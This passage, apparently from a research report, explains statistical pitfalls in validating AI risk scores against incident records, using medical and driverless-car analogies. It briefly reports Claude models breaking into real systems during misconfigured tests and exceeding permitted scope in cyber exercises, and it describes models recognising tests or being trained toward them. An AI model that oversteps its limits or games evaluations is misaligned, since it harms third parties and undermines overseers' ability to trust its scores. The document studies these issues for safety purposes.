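Medicine has the same paradox, because doctors use predicted risks to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically what happens to a prediction model's measured accuracy once doctors act on its predictions. It measures accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a random patient who had the outcome had a higher predicted risk than a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

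Suppose a model puts half of all patients in a high-risk group, where 30% will have a heart attack, and the other half in a low-risk group, where 10% will. The AUC is 0.66. Doctors then start treating the high-risk group, and its heart attack rate falls to 12%. The AUC drops to 0.53, barely better than guessing, while heart attacks fall from 20% of all patients to 11%. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it, even though treating the patients it flagged was preventing nearly half of the heart attacks.

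The main result of the analysis is the reverse case, in which a model does harm while its accuracy holds up or improves. For example, a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients might use a model to reserve it for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the groups and raises the model's AUC. The equivalent for AI would be a company that stops monitoring models with good scores and withdraws support from those with bad scores, whose faults then go unrepaired and cause the harm the scores predicted.

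Calibration, the other common measure of accuracy, doesn't solve the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes. Either the doctors treated everyone as before, or they changed the treatment only where it has no effect. Similarly, if developers add safeguards to every AI model with a forecast of 10 incidents per million sessions, and those models then have 10 per million, the safeguards have not reduced the incident rate.

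The proofs cover a simple setting in which patients fall into only two groups, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. The analysis used simulations but no patient records. For AI systems, the mix of users often changes after a release, which can alter accuracy by itself. A forecast can also fail because the score predicted poorly from the start. Unless someone has recorded the safeguards and measured their effect, a tester could excuse any failed warning by saying that the safeguards worked.

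Even a single model can have several sets of safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers divert requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is intended for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic expects the two to have similar levels of misaligned behaviour because the model is the same. Their incident rates could still differ widely because their safeguards and users are different.

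Acting on a risk can also make its incidents more visible. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of attack. Suppose closer monitoring made each incident with the flagged model in the table four times as likely to be recorded. Its recorded rate would then be twice that of the unflagged model instead of half, and the score would appear to be right only because of the closer monitoring.

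### Models kept from general release

Incident records cover only the systems that people use, and a bad score can keep a system out of use. The diagram has an arrow from the score to the decision to release a model, and another from that decision to the incident record. An analyst sees only the released models, whose scores vary less than those of all the models tested. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it weakens correlations.

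Let r be the correlation among all models, and u the spread of scores among the released models divided by the spread among all models. If incidents rise with the score in a straight line, the scatter around that line is the same everywhere, and release depends only on the score, the correlation among released models is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With a correlation of 0.6, the score accounts for 0.36 of the variation in incident rates, and other causes account for 0.64. Halving the spread of scores cuts the score's contribution to a quarter, or 0.09, but doesn't change the contribution of the other causes. The total variation is now 0.73, of which the score accounts for 12%, so the correlation falls to √0.12, or about 0.35.

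Withholding one extreme model can have an even larger effect. Suppose five models score 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, and the developer of the last one withholds it. The standard deviation of the scores falls by 60%, and according to the formula, a correlation of 0.6 would fall to about 0.29.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small number of partners for defensive work. Its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with an interval from 3 to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was a step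 up from earlier models. The public therefore couldn't use the model with the most alarming scores.

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that, a month after Mythos was released, early fears about it were "looking overstated" and people in cybersecurity were calmer than governments. They may have had good technical reasons to be calm, but the absence of a wave of attacks would not be a good reason, because most people who might have misused the model had no access to it.

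Other sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and whose launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of the tests had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others were too easy to show a difference between the models. On harder tests, the version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. The uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 is therefore evidence about models up to its level, but little evidence about more capable ones.

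The response to Mythos Preview also changed the records. At 21 organisations, the number of serious software flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Defenders were using the model to look for flaws, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and Epoch AI notes that the spending alone might explain the rise. Someone who counted reported flaws as harm could therefore mistake the results of this search for evidence that the warning had come true.

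Release decisions seldom depend on one score. Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model so far by nearly all of Anthropic's measures, but the company restricted it because of its hacking ability. A study of alignment scores would therefore lose a model from the safe end of the scale. Anthropic said its formal policy on catastrophic risks had not required the restriction. Without a published cut-off, outsiders can't easily work out how such decisions affect the sample.

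A decision that depends on two properties can create a link between them. Suppose every model has 2 incidents per million tasks, plus 4 more if it tends to cheat and 4 more if it is easy to misuse, and that the four combinations are equally common. Models that cheat then average 8 incidents and the others average 4, a ratio of 2. Now suppose developers hold back every model with both faults. The released models that cheat are all hard to misuse and have 6 incidents, while the others still average 4. The ratio drops to 1.5, although cheating still adds 4 incidents.

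### Training towards the score

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. When no one has trained models to score well on a test, the causal diagram has one arrow from the underlying tendency to the score and another from the tendency to incidents, so the score is informative about incidents. Training a model to score well adds an arrow from the training directly to the score. As more of the variation in scores comes through this arrow, the scores become less informative about incidents.

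The effect depends on whether developers train towards the test to the same degree. Suppose they do, and every model's score falls by 20 points without any change in behaviour. The models are still ranked correctly, so a buyer can use the scores to choose between them. But a forecast of harm based on the old relationship between score and harm will be too low for every model, which matters to an insurer setting premiums and to a regulator with a fixed ceiling.

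Uneven training towards the test also makes the ranking of models less accurate. Suppose the models' true tendencies have a standard deviation of 10 points and the test's noise has a standard deviation of 5, so the variances are 100 and 25. If the tendency has a correlation of 0.6 with incident rates, the score has a correlation of 0.6 × √(100/125), or about 0.54. Developers then start training towards the test, some much harder than others, which adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 15 points (a variance of 225). The correlation drops to 0.6 × √(100/350), or about 0.32. It would drop further if the developers of the most dangerous models had the strongest reason to train towards the test, because those models' scores would then improve the most.

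Training models towards a test can make its scores less predictive of harm. An old validation study can't reveal this, even if its scores preceded its incidents and its analysis was faultless, because it covers models that nobody had trained towards the test. Google's accidental penalty on Gemini's written reasoning had a similar effect within one training run. The effect doesn't require cheating. When a company responsibly fixes every fault a test reveals, the test becomes less informative about that company's remaining faults.

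### Remedies and their limits

Investigators can rule out some reverse causation by freezing each score before release and recording the date, model version and test items. This keeps later incidents from influencing the score, but earlier incidents can still affect it through the tests and the repairs made to the model, so investigators also need the incident history of the model's predecessors.

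A frozen score also goes out of date. Beus and colleagues found that a group's safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. The length of the period accounted for 39% of the variation between results, though there were only 11 results. AI systems can change faster than workplaces. Fable 5 had a new classifier within three weeks of its launch, so a score for the original system no longer described the one in use. Investigators could freeze a new score after each major change and use it to forecast only the incidents before the next one.

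It would help with the paradox of the flagged model if developers logged which safeguards were active in every session and whether any intervened. Investigators could then compare models under the same safeguards. The comparison fails if every flagged model has the safeguards and no unflagged model does. It can also mislead if developers give the strongest safeguards to the riskiest customers, because the safeguards will then appear linked to more incidents.

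Counting interventions as well as incidents would capture some of the harm that the safeguards prevented. But not every intervention prevents an incident. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the classifier it added in June flags even more of them. People would need to review a sample of the blocked requests to estimate how many could have led to harm.

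Held-out tests, whose items developers never see, make it harder to train towards a score and can reveal such training. If a model fails 5% of a benchmark's public items but 20% of equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public items or on something close to them. But a developer can still optimise for a private test without seeing its items, for example by submitting twenty versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score. Testers therefore need to limit attempts and keep writing new items, though neither step helps with models that recognise tests.

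The most direct answer to the safeguard paradox is to estimate the risk a model would pose without its safeguards. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give similar advice for medical models, which they think should predict what will happen under a stated treatment. The flagged model would then have two forecasts, 1 incident per million sessions with the safeguards and 10 without them. A customer needs the first, and a developer considering removing the safeguards needs the second.

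Investigators can check only the forecast with safeguards against ordinary records. To estimate the rate without safeguards, they divide the observed rate by the share of incidents that the safeguards let through, so small errors in that share can change the estimate greatly. An observed rate of 1 per million implies an underlying rate of 10 per million if the safeguards prevent 90% of incidents, but 5 if they prevent 80% and 20 if they prevent 95%. The share usually comes from tests, which also need validating.

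Developers can also test a model with its safeguards removed, as Anthropic did when it used a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview for some of its assessments of catastrophic risk. This shows what the model can do without safeguards, but the result is another test score, not an incident rate. Checking that score against real harm would require releasing the model to the public without the safeguards meant to prevent that harm.

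Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to a model's predictions and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. For ordinary harms, a developer could similarly show risk scores to a random half of its business customers and compare incident rates between the two halves. This would test whether showing the scores prevents harm, even if people's reactions to them had removed any association between scores and incidents.

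## Specificity and negative controls

A developer that will not hide risk scores from half its customers has to rely on ordinary records, which are biased. Investigators can sometimes detect a bias with a negative control, which tests for an association where there should be none. Negative controls grew out of Hill's viewpoint of specificity.

In its strict form, specificity means that an exposure causes one disease and the disease has no other cause. Shimonovich and colleagues trace it to Robert Koch's rules for identifying the germ behind an infection, and add that epidemiologists rarely find it unless doctors define a disease by its cause, as they define tuberculosis by its bacillus. Hill warned against relying on it too heavily. Milk can carry scarlet fever, diphtheria, typhoid and several other diseases, so anyone who required each cause to have only one effect would have wrongly ruled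 it out as a cause. Critics of the link between smoking and lung cancer objected that smokers also died more often from many other causes. Hill answered that if other causes of death rose by 10% to 50% and lung cancer by 900% to 1,000%, the size of the increase was specific to lung cancer.

AI incidents are no more specific to a single cause than most diseases are. An agent that tends to cheat might delete files, falsify a report or overspend a budget, but misread instructions and faulty tools also cause files to disappear. An association with several kinds of harm therefore doesn't make a cheating score less credible.

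Hill's study of Lancashire cotton mills, done in about 1930, shows what is useful about specificity. Workers in the cardroom, where machines cleaned the raw cotton, had over three times as much respiratory illness as other workers in the same mills, but no more illness of other kinds. If the cardroom had employed frailer people, or if its workers had been more willing to report sick, they should have had more of the other illnesses too.

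Kenneth Rothman dismissed specificity as "useless and misleading" in his 1986 textbook, *Modern Epidemiology*. Davey Smith (2019), in *Post–Modern Epidemiology*, notes the irony that the same school of researchers now praises negative controls, which are based on specificity.

### Two conditions

Marc Lipsitch and two colleagues popularised the term among epidemiologists in 2010. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, explain the two conditions that a control must meet under their approach:

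- No causal link. An outcome control is an outcome that the exposure does not affect. An exposure control is an exposure that does not affect the outcome.
- Shared bias. Whatever might distort the association under study must distort the control in a similar way.

Researchers repeat their analysis with a negative control in place of the real outcome or exposure. If they still find an association, it must come from bias or chance.

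Few candidates meet both conditions, because things that share a bias often share causes and effects too. Shimonovich and colleagues looked for an exposure control for their example of drinking and tuberculosis, where overcrowded housing was the confounder. Smoking, air pollution, homelessness and malnutrition are all associated with overcrowding, but they are also associated with tuberculosis in other ways, so none of them would be a suitable control.

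### Flu vaccine before the flu season

Many studies had found that older people who received a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who did not. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) checked this in 72,527 people aged 65 and over, followed for eight years. Its outcome controls were deaths and hospital stays outside the flu season. The figures are the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people:

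| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely than unvaccinated people to die even before flu season began, when hardly anyone had flu. The study's conclusion was that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. The controls meet both conditions fairly well, since the vaccine had almost nothing to prevent in those months and all the figures came from the same people and records.

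The bias also faded over time, perhaps because some vaccinated people later fell ill. If it faded steadily and the vaccine had no effect, the ratio during the season should be about midway between the ratios before and after it on a logarithmic scale. For deaths that is √(0.39 × 0.74), or 0.54, and for pneumonia it is √(0.72 × 0.95), or 0.83. The observed ratios were 0.56 and 0.82, so bias alone could have produced the whole apparent benefit.

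The vaccine may still have prevented some deaths. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a review of such studies, cites an estimate that flu accounts for less than 10% of deaths at this age. Even a vaccine that prevented every flu death would reduce deaths from all causes by less than 10%, and a bias this large could easily hide that effect.

Adjusting for the patients' diagnoses moved the ratios further from 1 in every period. Without the negative control, researchers might have taken this shift as stronger evidence for the vaccine. After adjustment, nearly half of the studies in the review still found a significant benefit outside the flu season.

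An exposure control tests an exposure that shouldn't affect the outcome. *Association of Influenza Vaccination With SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Associated Hospitalization and Mortality* found that older people vaccinated against flu had a 22% to 24% lower risk of catching the virus that causes COVID-19. But people who had previously had a routine health examination also had a 15% lower risk. An examination doesn't block a virus, so at least part of the vaccine's apparent benefit probably came from other differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't.

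### Outcome controls for a risk score

Suppose researchers count press reports and find three times as many agent mishaps per session for models with high cheating scores as for those with low scores. They suspect journalists watch the developers of the high-score models more closely. As an outcome control, they could count events the press would also report but cheating should not affect, such as service outages or local disputes over data centres.

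Outages could be linked to a tendency to cheat in two ways, although the two seem causally unrelated. A developer may use its own agents to maintain its servers, and an agent that fakes a test result could let a fault through. A good score may also attract customers who then overload the service. Outages meet the shared-bias condition even less well. An outage affects many users at once, so journalists hear about it without investigating, but a deleted file may stay private. Outages also don't increase in proportion to sessions, so dividing them by sessions would make small developers look worst.

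A better way to use outages is to measure press attention directly. Many online services publish a log of their outages. If newspapers covered 30% of one developer's logged outages and 10% of another's, that would suggest unequal attention, regardless of how many sessions each developer had. This comparison would still depend on both developers logging outages equally well.

Data-centre disputes better meet the causal condition. A model's cheating can hardly affect a planning dispute, except perhaps slowly, by changing the model's sales and therefore how much its developer builds. But the reporters covering these disputes are often different people, who work for local papers near the site. A developer that rents its computing may also go unmentioned, because the reports will name the data centre's owner.

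Neither control would reveal a difference in how customers use the models. To detect one, researchers need an event that affects agent work more often than chat, whichever model the customer uses. One candidate is a job that fails because the customer's own network goes down. Long agent jobs are more exposed to such failures than short chats, and the agent's honesty does not affect the network. The press would be unlikely to report these failures, so the data would have to come from customers' logs.

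Researchers can also create controls by shifting the timing of the exposure or outcome. In a study of air pollution and deaths, for example, deaths on the day before the pollution can serve as an outcome control, and pollution on the day after the deaths can serve as an exposure control (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025, *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*).

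The AI equivalent of the outcome control is incidents at the same developer before the model's release, which the model can't have caused. But its predecessor probably came from similar training and may have had a similar tendency to cheat, so the score could be associated with the earlier incidents even if it is sound. The equivalent exposure control is the score of the developer's next model. It fails because the developer may respond to incidents by repairing that model, which changes its score, whereas deaths do not change the next day's pollution.

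### Exposure controls for a risk score

For an exposure control, researchers keep mishaps as the outcome but replace the cheating score with one that has no path to harm, such as a trivia test score. If trivia scores predict mishaps as well as cheating scores do, something other than cheating may explain both associations.

The trivia test shares some of the biases, because trivia scores, like cheating scores, vary by developer and release date. But it may not meet the causal condition. Trivia scores rise with general capability, which may affect nearly everything a model does, including mishaps. An association between trivia scores and mishaps could therefore reflect a real effect of capability. That would be a reason to measure capability, but it would not show that the link between cheating and mishaps is false.

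*Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) defines an exposure control as something that affects the outcome only through the exposure of interest, if at all. This definition allows for the possibility that capability increases mishaps by making models better at cheating. If it does, researchers would have to compare trivia scores among models with the same cheating score, and there may be too few such models.

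A random variable also makes a poor negative control because it carries no bias, as *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) warns. In a study of diet, other foods are probably good controls, but the last digit of a person's postcode is not. For an AI risk metric, the last digit of a model's release date would be an equally poor control.

A measure of style, such as how often each model answers with a bulleted list, might be a better negative control than either. Using bulleted lists can't cause a model to delete a file, but it probably varies with the developer, the period and whether the developer trained the model mainly for chat. It would be a poor control for confounding by capability, and researchers would first need to check that it varies with the confounders they suspect.

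### What each result would mean

Take the threefold rate of mishaps again. These are five results that an outcome control might give:

| Control's rate ratio (95% interval) | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (0.9 to 1.1) | Little sign of the bias that the control shares, though other biases may remain |
| 1.5 (1.3 to 1.7) | Some bias, whose size in the main result is unknown |
| 2.9 (2.5 to 3.4) | Bias could explain the whole association, though cheating may still have an effect |
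| 0.5 (0.4 to 0.6) | Bias runs the other way and may be hiding part of a real effect |
| 1.0 (0.4 to 2.7) | Too little data to tell |

The last row shows the result if each group had eight control events and equal use. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/8 + 1/8), or 0.5, so the interval runs from e^(−0.98) to e^(0.98), or about 0.38 to 2.7. If bias had inflated the main result of 3.0 by a factor of 2.7, the ratio without that bias would be only 3.0/2.7, or 1.1. With this few events, even a control ratio of exactly 1 would leave almost the whole association open to doubt.

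A ratio of 1 can mislead even with plenty of data, because two biases may cancel out. The press might be twice as likely to report an outage at a high-score developer, while those developers have half as many outages because their services are less crowded. The ratio of reported outages would then be 1, but reports of mishaps would still be biased.

Dividing 3.0 by a control ratio of 1.5 gives a corrected ratio of 2, which is right only if both associations are biased by the same factor. Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that the bias may differ in size or even direction. Suppose closer attention raises the chance that the press reports an outage from 80% to 96%, and the chance that it reports a mishap from 1% to 3%. The control ratio is only 1.2 because the press already covered most outages, but the same attention triples reported mishaps. Dividing 3.0 by 1.2 would give 2.5 when the true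 ratio is 1.

More elaborate corrections need other assumptions. Penning de Vries and Groenwold examine one method that, in its basic form, assumes the exposure changes the outcome by the same amount for everyone. That assumption would fail here, because cheating by an agent can lose a user's database, while cheating in a chat without tools can't. Bots and colleagues add that corrections based on exposure controls are unreliable when the exposure or the control contains measurement error, as AI test scores do. Davey Smith favors a more modest role for negative controls and objects to using them to "correct" estimates at all.

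Negative controls are also poor at detecting errors that weaken associations, such as attributing incidents to the wrong model. Positive controls, which test for an effect that researchers already know exists, can help detect these errors. Hunter and colleagues describe a laboratory search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film, in which researchers include an antibiotic known to work. If the film grows anyway, something is wrong with the experiment. For AI, agents with permission to delete files should cause more file losses than chatbots without it. If the incident records don't show that difference, finding no association between a cheating score and harm is very weak evidence that the score doesn't predict harm.

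Researchers should decide in advance which bias they are looking for, what direction they expect it to take, and what they will count as a null result, but few do. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% did not name the type of bias, and only 4.3% (about eight) explained why the control should share it.

### Negative controls in AI evaluations

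No published AI evaluation appears to have used a negative control to check whether a risk score's association with real incidents comes from bias. Some AI researchers do use negative controls within their tests. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether models remember to act on something from earlier in a conversation. It includes scenarios where the model should do nothing and counts any intervention as a false alarm.

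*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) is a useful warning about controls that can't fail. It studies rubrics that AI models write for grading other models' answers. Some of its tasks have no correct answer, and an attacker tries to get a confident false answer past the rubric. A rubric could resist every attack simply by rewarding evasive answers, so the researchers also tested rubrics from three Claude models on 48 tasks that did have a correct answer. In all 144 cases, the correct answer ranked above both a needless refusal and a confident mistake.

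Passing the negative control is weak evidence that a rubric is good. A crude rubric that rewarded decisiveness and penalised hedging also made no errors in 36 checks, even though attackers had exploited it 64% of the time on the hard impossible tasks. The control also used wrong answers that were fixed in advance, whereas the attackers could adapt.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, shows how to quantify this weakness. Suppose a method picks the right item out of 100 in 90% of trials. If it would succeed only 1% of the time when the claim under test is false, success is 90 times as likely when the claim is true. But if a demanding control shows that the method succeeds 30% of the time even when the claim is false, success is only 3 times as likely when the claim is true. The paper therefore recommends using a control to measure how often the result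 appears, instead of assuming the rate expected by chance.

### Empirical calibration

A single control may have its own peculiar bias. Schuemie and colleagues instead use many controls to estimate how large the biases in a study tend to be, and then ask whether the main result stands out from them. They call this empirical calibration, and it has four steps:

1. Choose many controls with no causal link.
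2. Run the same analysis on each and record the logarithm of its ratio.
3. Fit a normal distribution to these results, after allowing for the sampling error in each. Its mean μ is the average bias, and its standard deviation σ is the spread of the biases.
4. Compare the main result with that distribution.

An ordinary significance test divides the logarithm of the main ratio, y, by its standard error, s. The calibrated version is

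z = (y − μ) / √(s² + σ²)

By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

Schuemie and colleagues tested designs from published drug studies for bias, using drugs with no known link to the outcome as controls. They found 37 controls for acute liver injury, 34 of them with enough data, and 67 for bleeding in the upper digestive tract, 46 of them with enough data. If the designs were free of bias, about 5% of the controls should have shown a statistically significant association by chance, but 50% did in the liver study and 72% in the main bleeding study.

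For the antidepressant sertraline, the odds of bleeding appeared to be 2.2 times as high, with a p-value below 0.001. The logarithm of 2.2 is 0.79 and the standard error was about 0.07, so the ordinary z is about 11. But the controls, which were drugs that don't cause bleeding, had an average bias of 0.90, so a typical one seemed to multiply the odds by about 2.5. The spread of that bias was 0.35, which makes the calibrated z about −0.3, and Schuemie and colleagues report a p-value of 0.71. The study could not distinguish sertraline from the controls. The association between isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and liver injury remained statistically significant after calibration, with an odds ratio of 4.0 and a calibrated p-value of 0.01.

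More data reduces the standard error, s, but not the spread of bias across negative controls, σ. In the isoniazid study, σ was 0.54. With that spread and an average bias of zero, a ratio would have to exceed e^(1.96 × 0.54), or about 2.9, to be statistically significant even with unlimited data. If AI incident records were as biased, a twofold difference between models would not be significant, however many incidents were recorded.

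Even a small bias matters in a large study. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 negative control outcomes. The typical bias was only about 6%, but ten of the controls were significant before calibration and none were afterwards. After calibration, none of the eight skin diseases remained significantly associated with stress.

Calibration makes real effects harder to detect. It also replaces the shared-bias condition for each control with an assumption about the whole set. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* calls the biases "exchangeable", meaning that the bias in the main result could have come from the same distribution as the controls' biases. Nobody can verify this assumption. According to Bots and colleagues, calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when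 the controls don't represent the relevant biases.

### Finding enough controls for AI

Researchers have built dozens of benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, translation and other skills, so it would be easy to collect 37 or even 67 scores for each model to use as exposure controls. But many of these scores rise and fall together. If the biases of 40 controls have an average pairwise correlation of 0.5, they estimate the average bias only as precisely as about two independent controls would (40 / (1 + 39 × 0.5) ≈ 2).

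If capability affects incidents, it could make most of the benchmark scores invalid as controls, not just the few that Schuemie and colleagues argue would do little damage. The calibration would then treat a real effect of capability as bias, and a real effect of cheating might not stand out from it.

Drug researchers also have far better evidence for choosing controls. Schuemie and colleagues started with every drug that had a current product label and excluded those that the label, a reference book or earlier studies linked to the outcome. AI researchers have no comparable catalogue of which model properties cause which harms.

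There would be fewer negative control outcomes at the level of developers. Outages, data-centre disputes, trademark suits, office leases and billing errors might provide one or two dozen, but all of them would be measured across the same few companies. If one developer gets unusual press attention, that attention will distort most of these controls in the same direction.

Insurers may have a better supply of negative controls, because they can compare thousands of customers instead of a handful of developers. A business that insures its AI agents may also insure its buildings, vehicles and equipment. The agents don't cause burst pipes, dented vans or stolen laptops, so claims for these losses could serve as negative control outcomes. How careful a customer is and how readily it claims would likely bias these claims as well as claims for agent mishaps. If customers using models with high risk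 scores also made more claims for burst pipes, the insurer would have reason to suspect that the customers themselves differ, regardless of how the models behave.

An insurer with several dozen types of claim could attempt a calibration as large as those in the drug studies. It would have to account for differences between businesses, since a software company owns few vans and may run many agents. The controls would not detect any bias specific to AI use, such as customers giving their most dangerous tasks to one model.

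## How many incidents a test needs

Even unbiased records are of little use if they contain too few incidents. With eight control events in each group of models, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.7, and eight mishaps in each group would give no more precise an estimate. The number of incidents needed depends on how large a difference investigators want to detect, so they can calculate that number before collecting data.

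### A clean record

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a mishap. If the chance of a mishap is p on every task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record over n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the mishap rate is 0.3%. If customers give the agent ten million tasks, the test result is compatible with up to 30,000 mishaps. Lowering the bound to one per million would take three million clean tasks. A single mishap during the test raises the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n.

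Williams and colleagues set in advance a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. This equals 3/n, where n is 100,000 replies.

The rule assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that monitoring catches every mishap. If it catches only one in five, the bound is 15/n. Abraham and colleagues allow for this in their phases of incident emergence, where they treat a record with no incidents as "absence of evidence" rather than evidence that a harm doesn't occur.

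### Comparing two agents

Two agents with clean records can't be ranked at all. Once there are incidents, and if both agents do the same amount of work, the comparison works like a test of whether a coin is fair. If the riskier agent has R times the incident rate of the other, each incident comes from it with probability P = R/(1 + R). For a doubled rate, P is two thirds. The total number of incidents needed is approximately

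N = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(P(1 − P)))² / (P − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The last column of this table assumes that the safer agent has one incident per million tasks:

| Rate ratio | Incidents needed in all | Tasks needed with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 947 | 430 million |
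| 1.5 | 194 | 78 million |
| 2 | 68 | 23 million |
| 3 | 29 | 7 million |
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 million |

Smaller differences take more incidents to detect. An insurer might well care about a rate 1.2 times as high, but detecting it takes 14 times as many incidents as detecting a doubled rate.

These figures include only recorded incidents. In the earlier example of deleted files, only 3 of every 10,000 deletions reached a public database. At that rate, 68 entries would require about 227,000 deletions.

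The formula also treats incidents as independent, but they often come in groups. If each fault in an agent causes five incidents before somebody repairs it, the study needs 68 faults, or 340 incidents, to detect a doubled rate.

An incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. It found three cases in which a model had broken into a real outside system. After a fourth case came to light, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Three in 141,000 is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million. The first rate is about 2,500 times the second, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from work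 in which such a break-in was unlikely.

All four cases also came from tests built by one outside partner. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet, although the model had been told it was in a closed simulation. Because the four incidents came from one partner's mistake, they are closer to one observation than to four for estimating how often this happens.

### Comparing ten developers

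To validate a metric, investigators need more than two systems, because two systems can differ in many ways besides their scores. If they have one score and one incident rate for each of ten developers, the correlation must exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true correlation must be about 0.79. With five developers, the significance threshold rises to 0.88.

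Few real relationships are that strong, and noisy records make them look weaker still. In the earlier calculation, patchy incident data reduced a true correlation of 0.6 to an observed 0.29. Detecting a correlation of 0.29 with 80% power requires data from about 91 developers, far more than make leading models.

A small study can mislead even when it finds a significant result. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of ten developers can find a significant positive correlation only if its estimate is at least twice the true value. Readers who see only the significant studies will think the metric predicts harm much better than it does.

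The obvious way to enlarge the sample is to count models instead of developers. But a company often builds one model from another, trains both on much the same data, sells them to the same customers and watches them with the same monitors. Their scores and incident rates therefore resemble each other for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the score predicts harm. With m models per developer, the effective number of models is roughly

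total models / (1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same developer, and r₂ is the same for their incident rates. If ten developers have four models each and both correlations are 0.9, the 40 models carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. An analyst who treated them as 40 would accept any correlation above 0.31 as significant, when the threshold for 12 is 0.58.

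Repeated runs of one model have the same weakness. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with an interval from about 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The interval applies to further runs of the same model on the same exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off. Running the exercise 4,300 times would narrow the interval to a couple of percentage points, but the results would still cover only one model and one exercise.

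### Miles without a driver

Driverless cars are the best case for judging a system by its incidents, because their makers record how many miles they drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

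Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing with 80% power that it was 20% below the human rate would take 11 billion. Testing the injury rate takes fewer miles because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the test that needed 275 million miles for deaths would need 3.9 million.

Later results fit this pattern. In 2025, a team from Waymo, the largest American operator, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel to human drivers' crashes in the same cities and on the same kinds of road (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*). The Waymo crashes came from mandatory federal reports. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with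 a suspected serious injury. The rate of injury crashes in collisions with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

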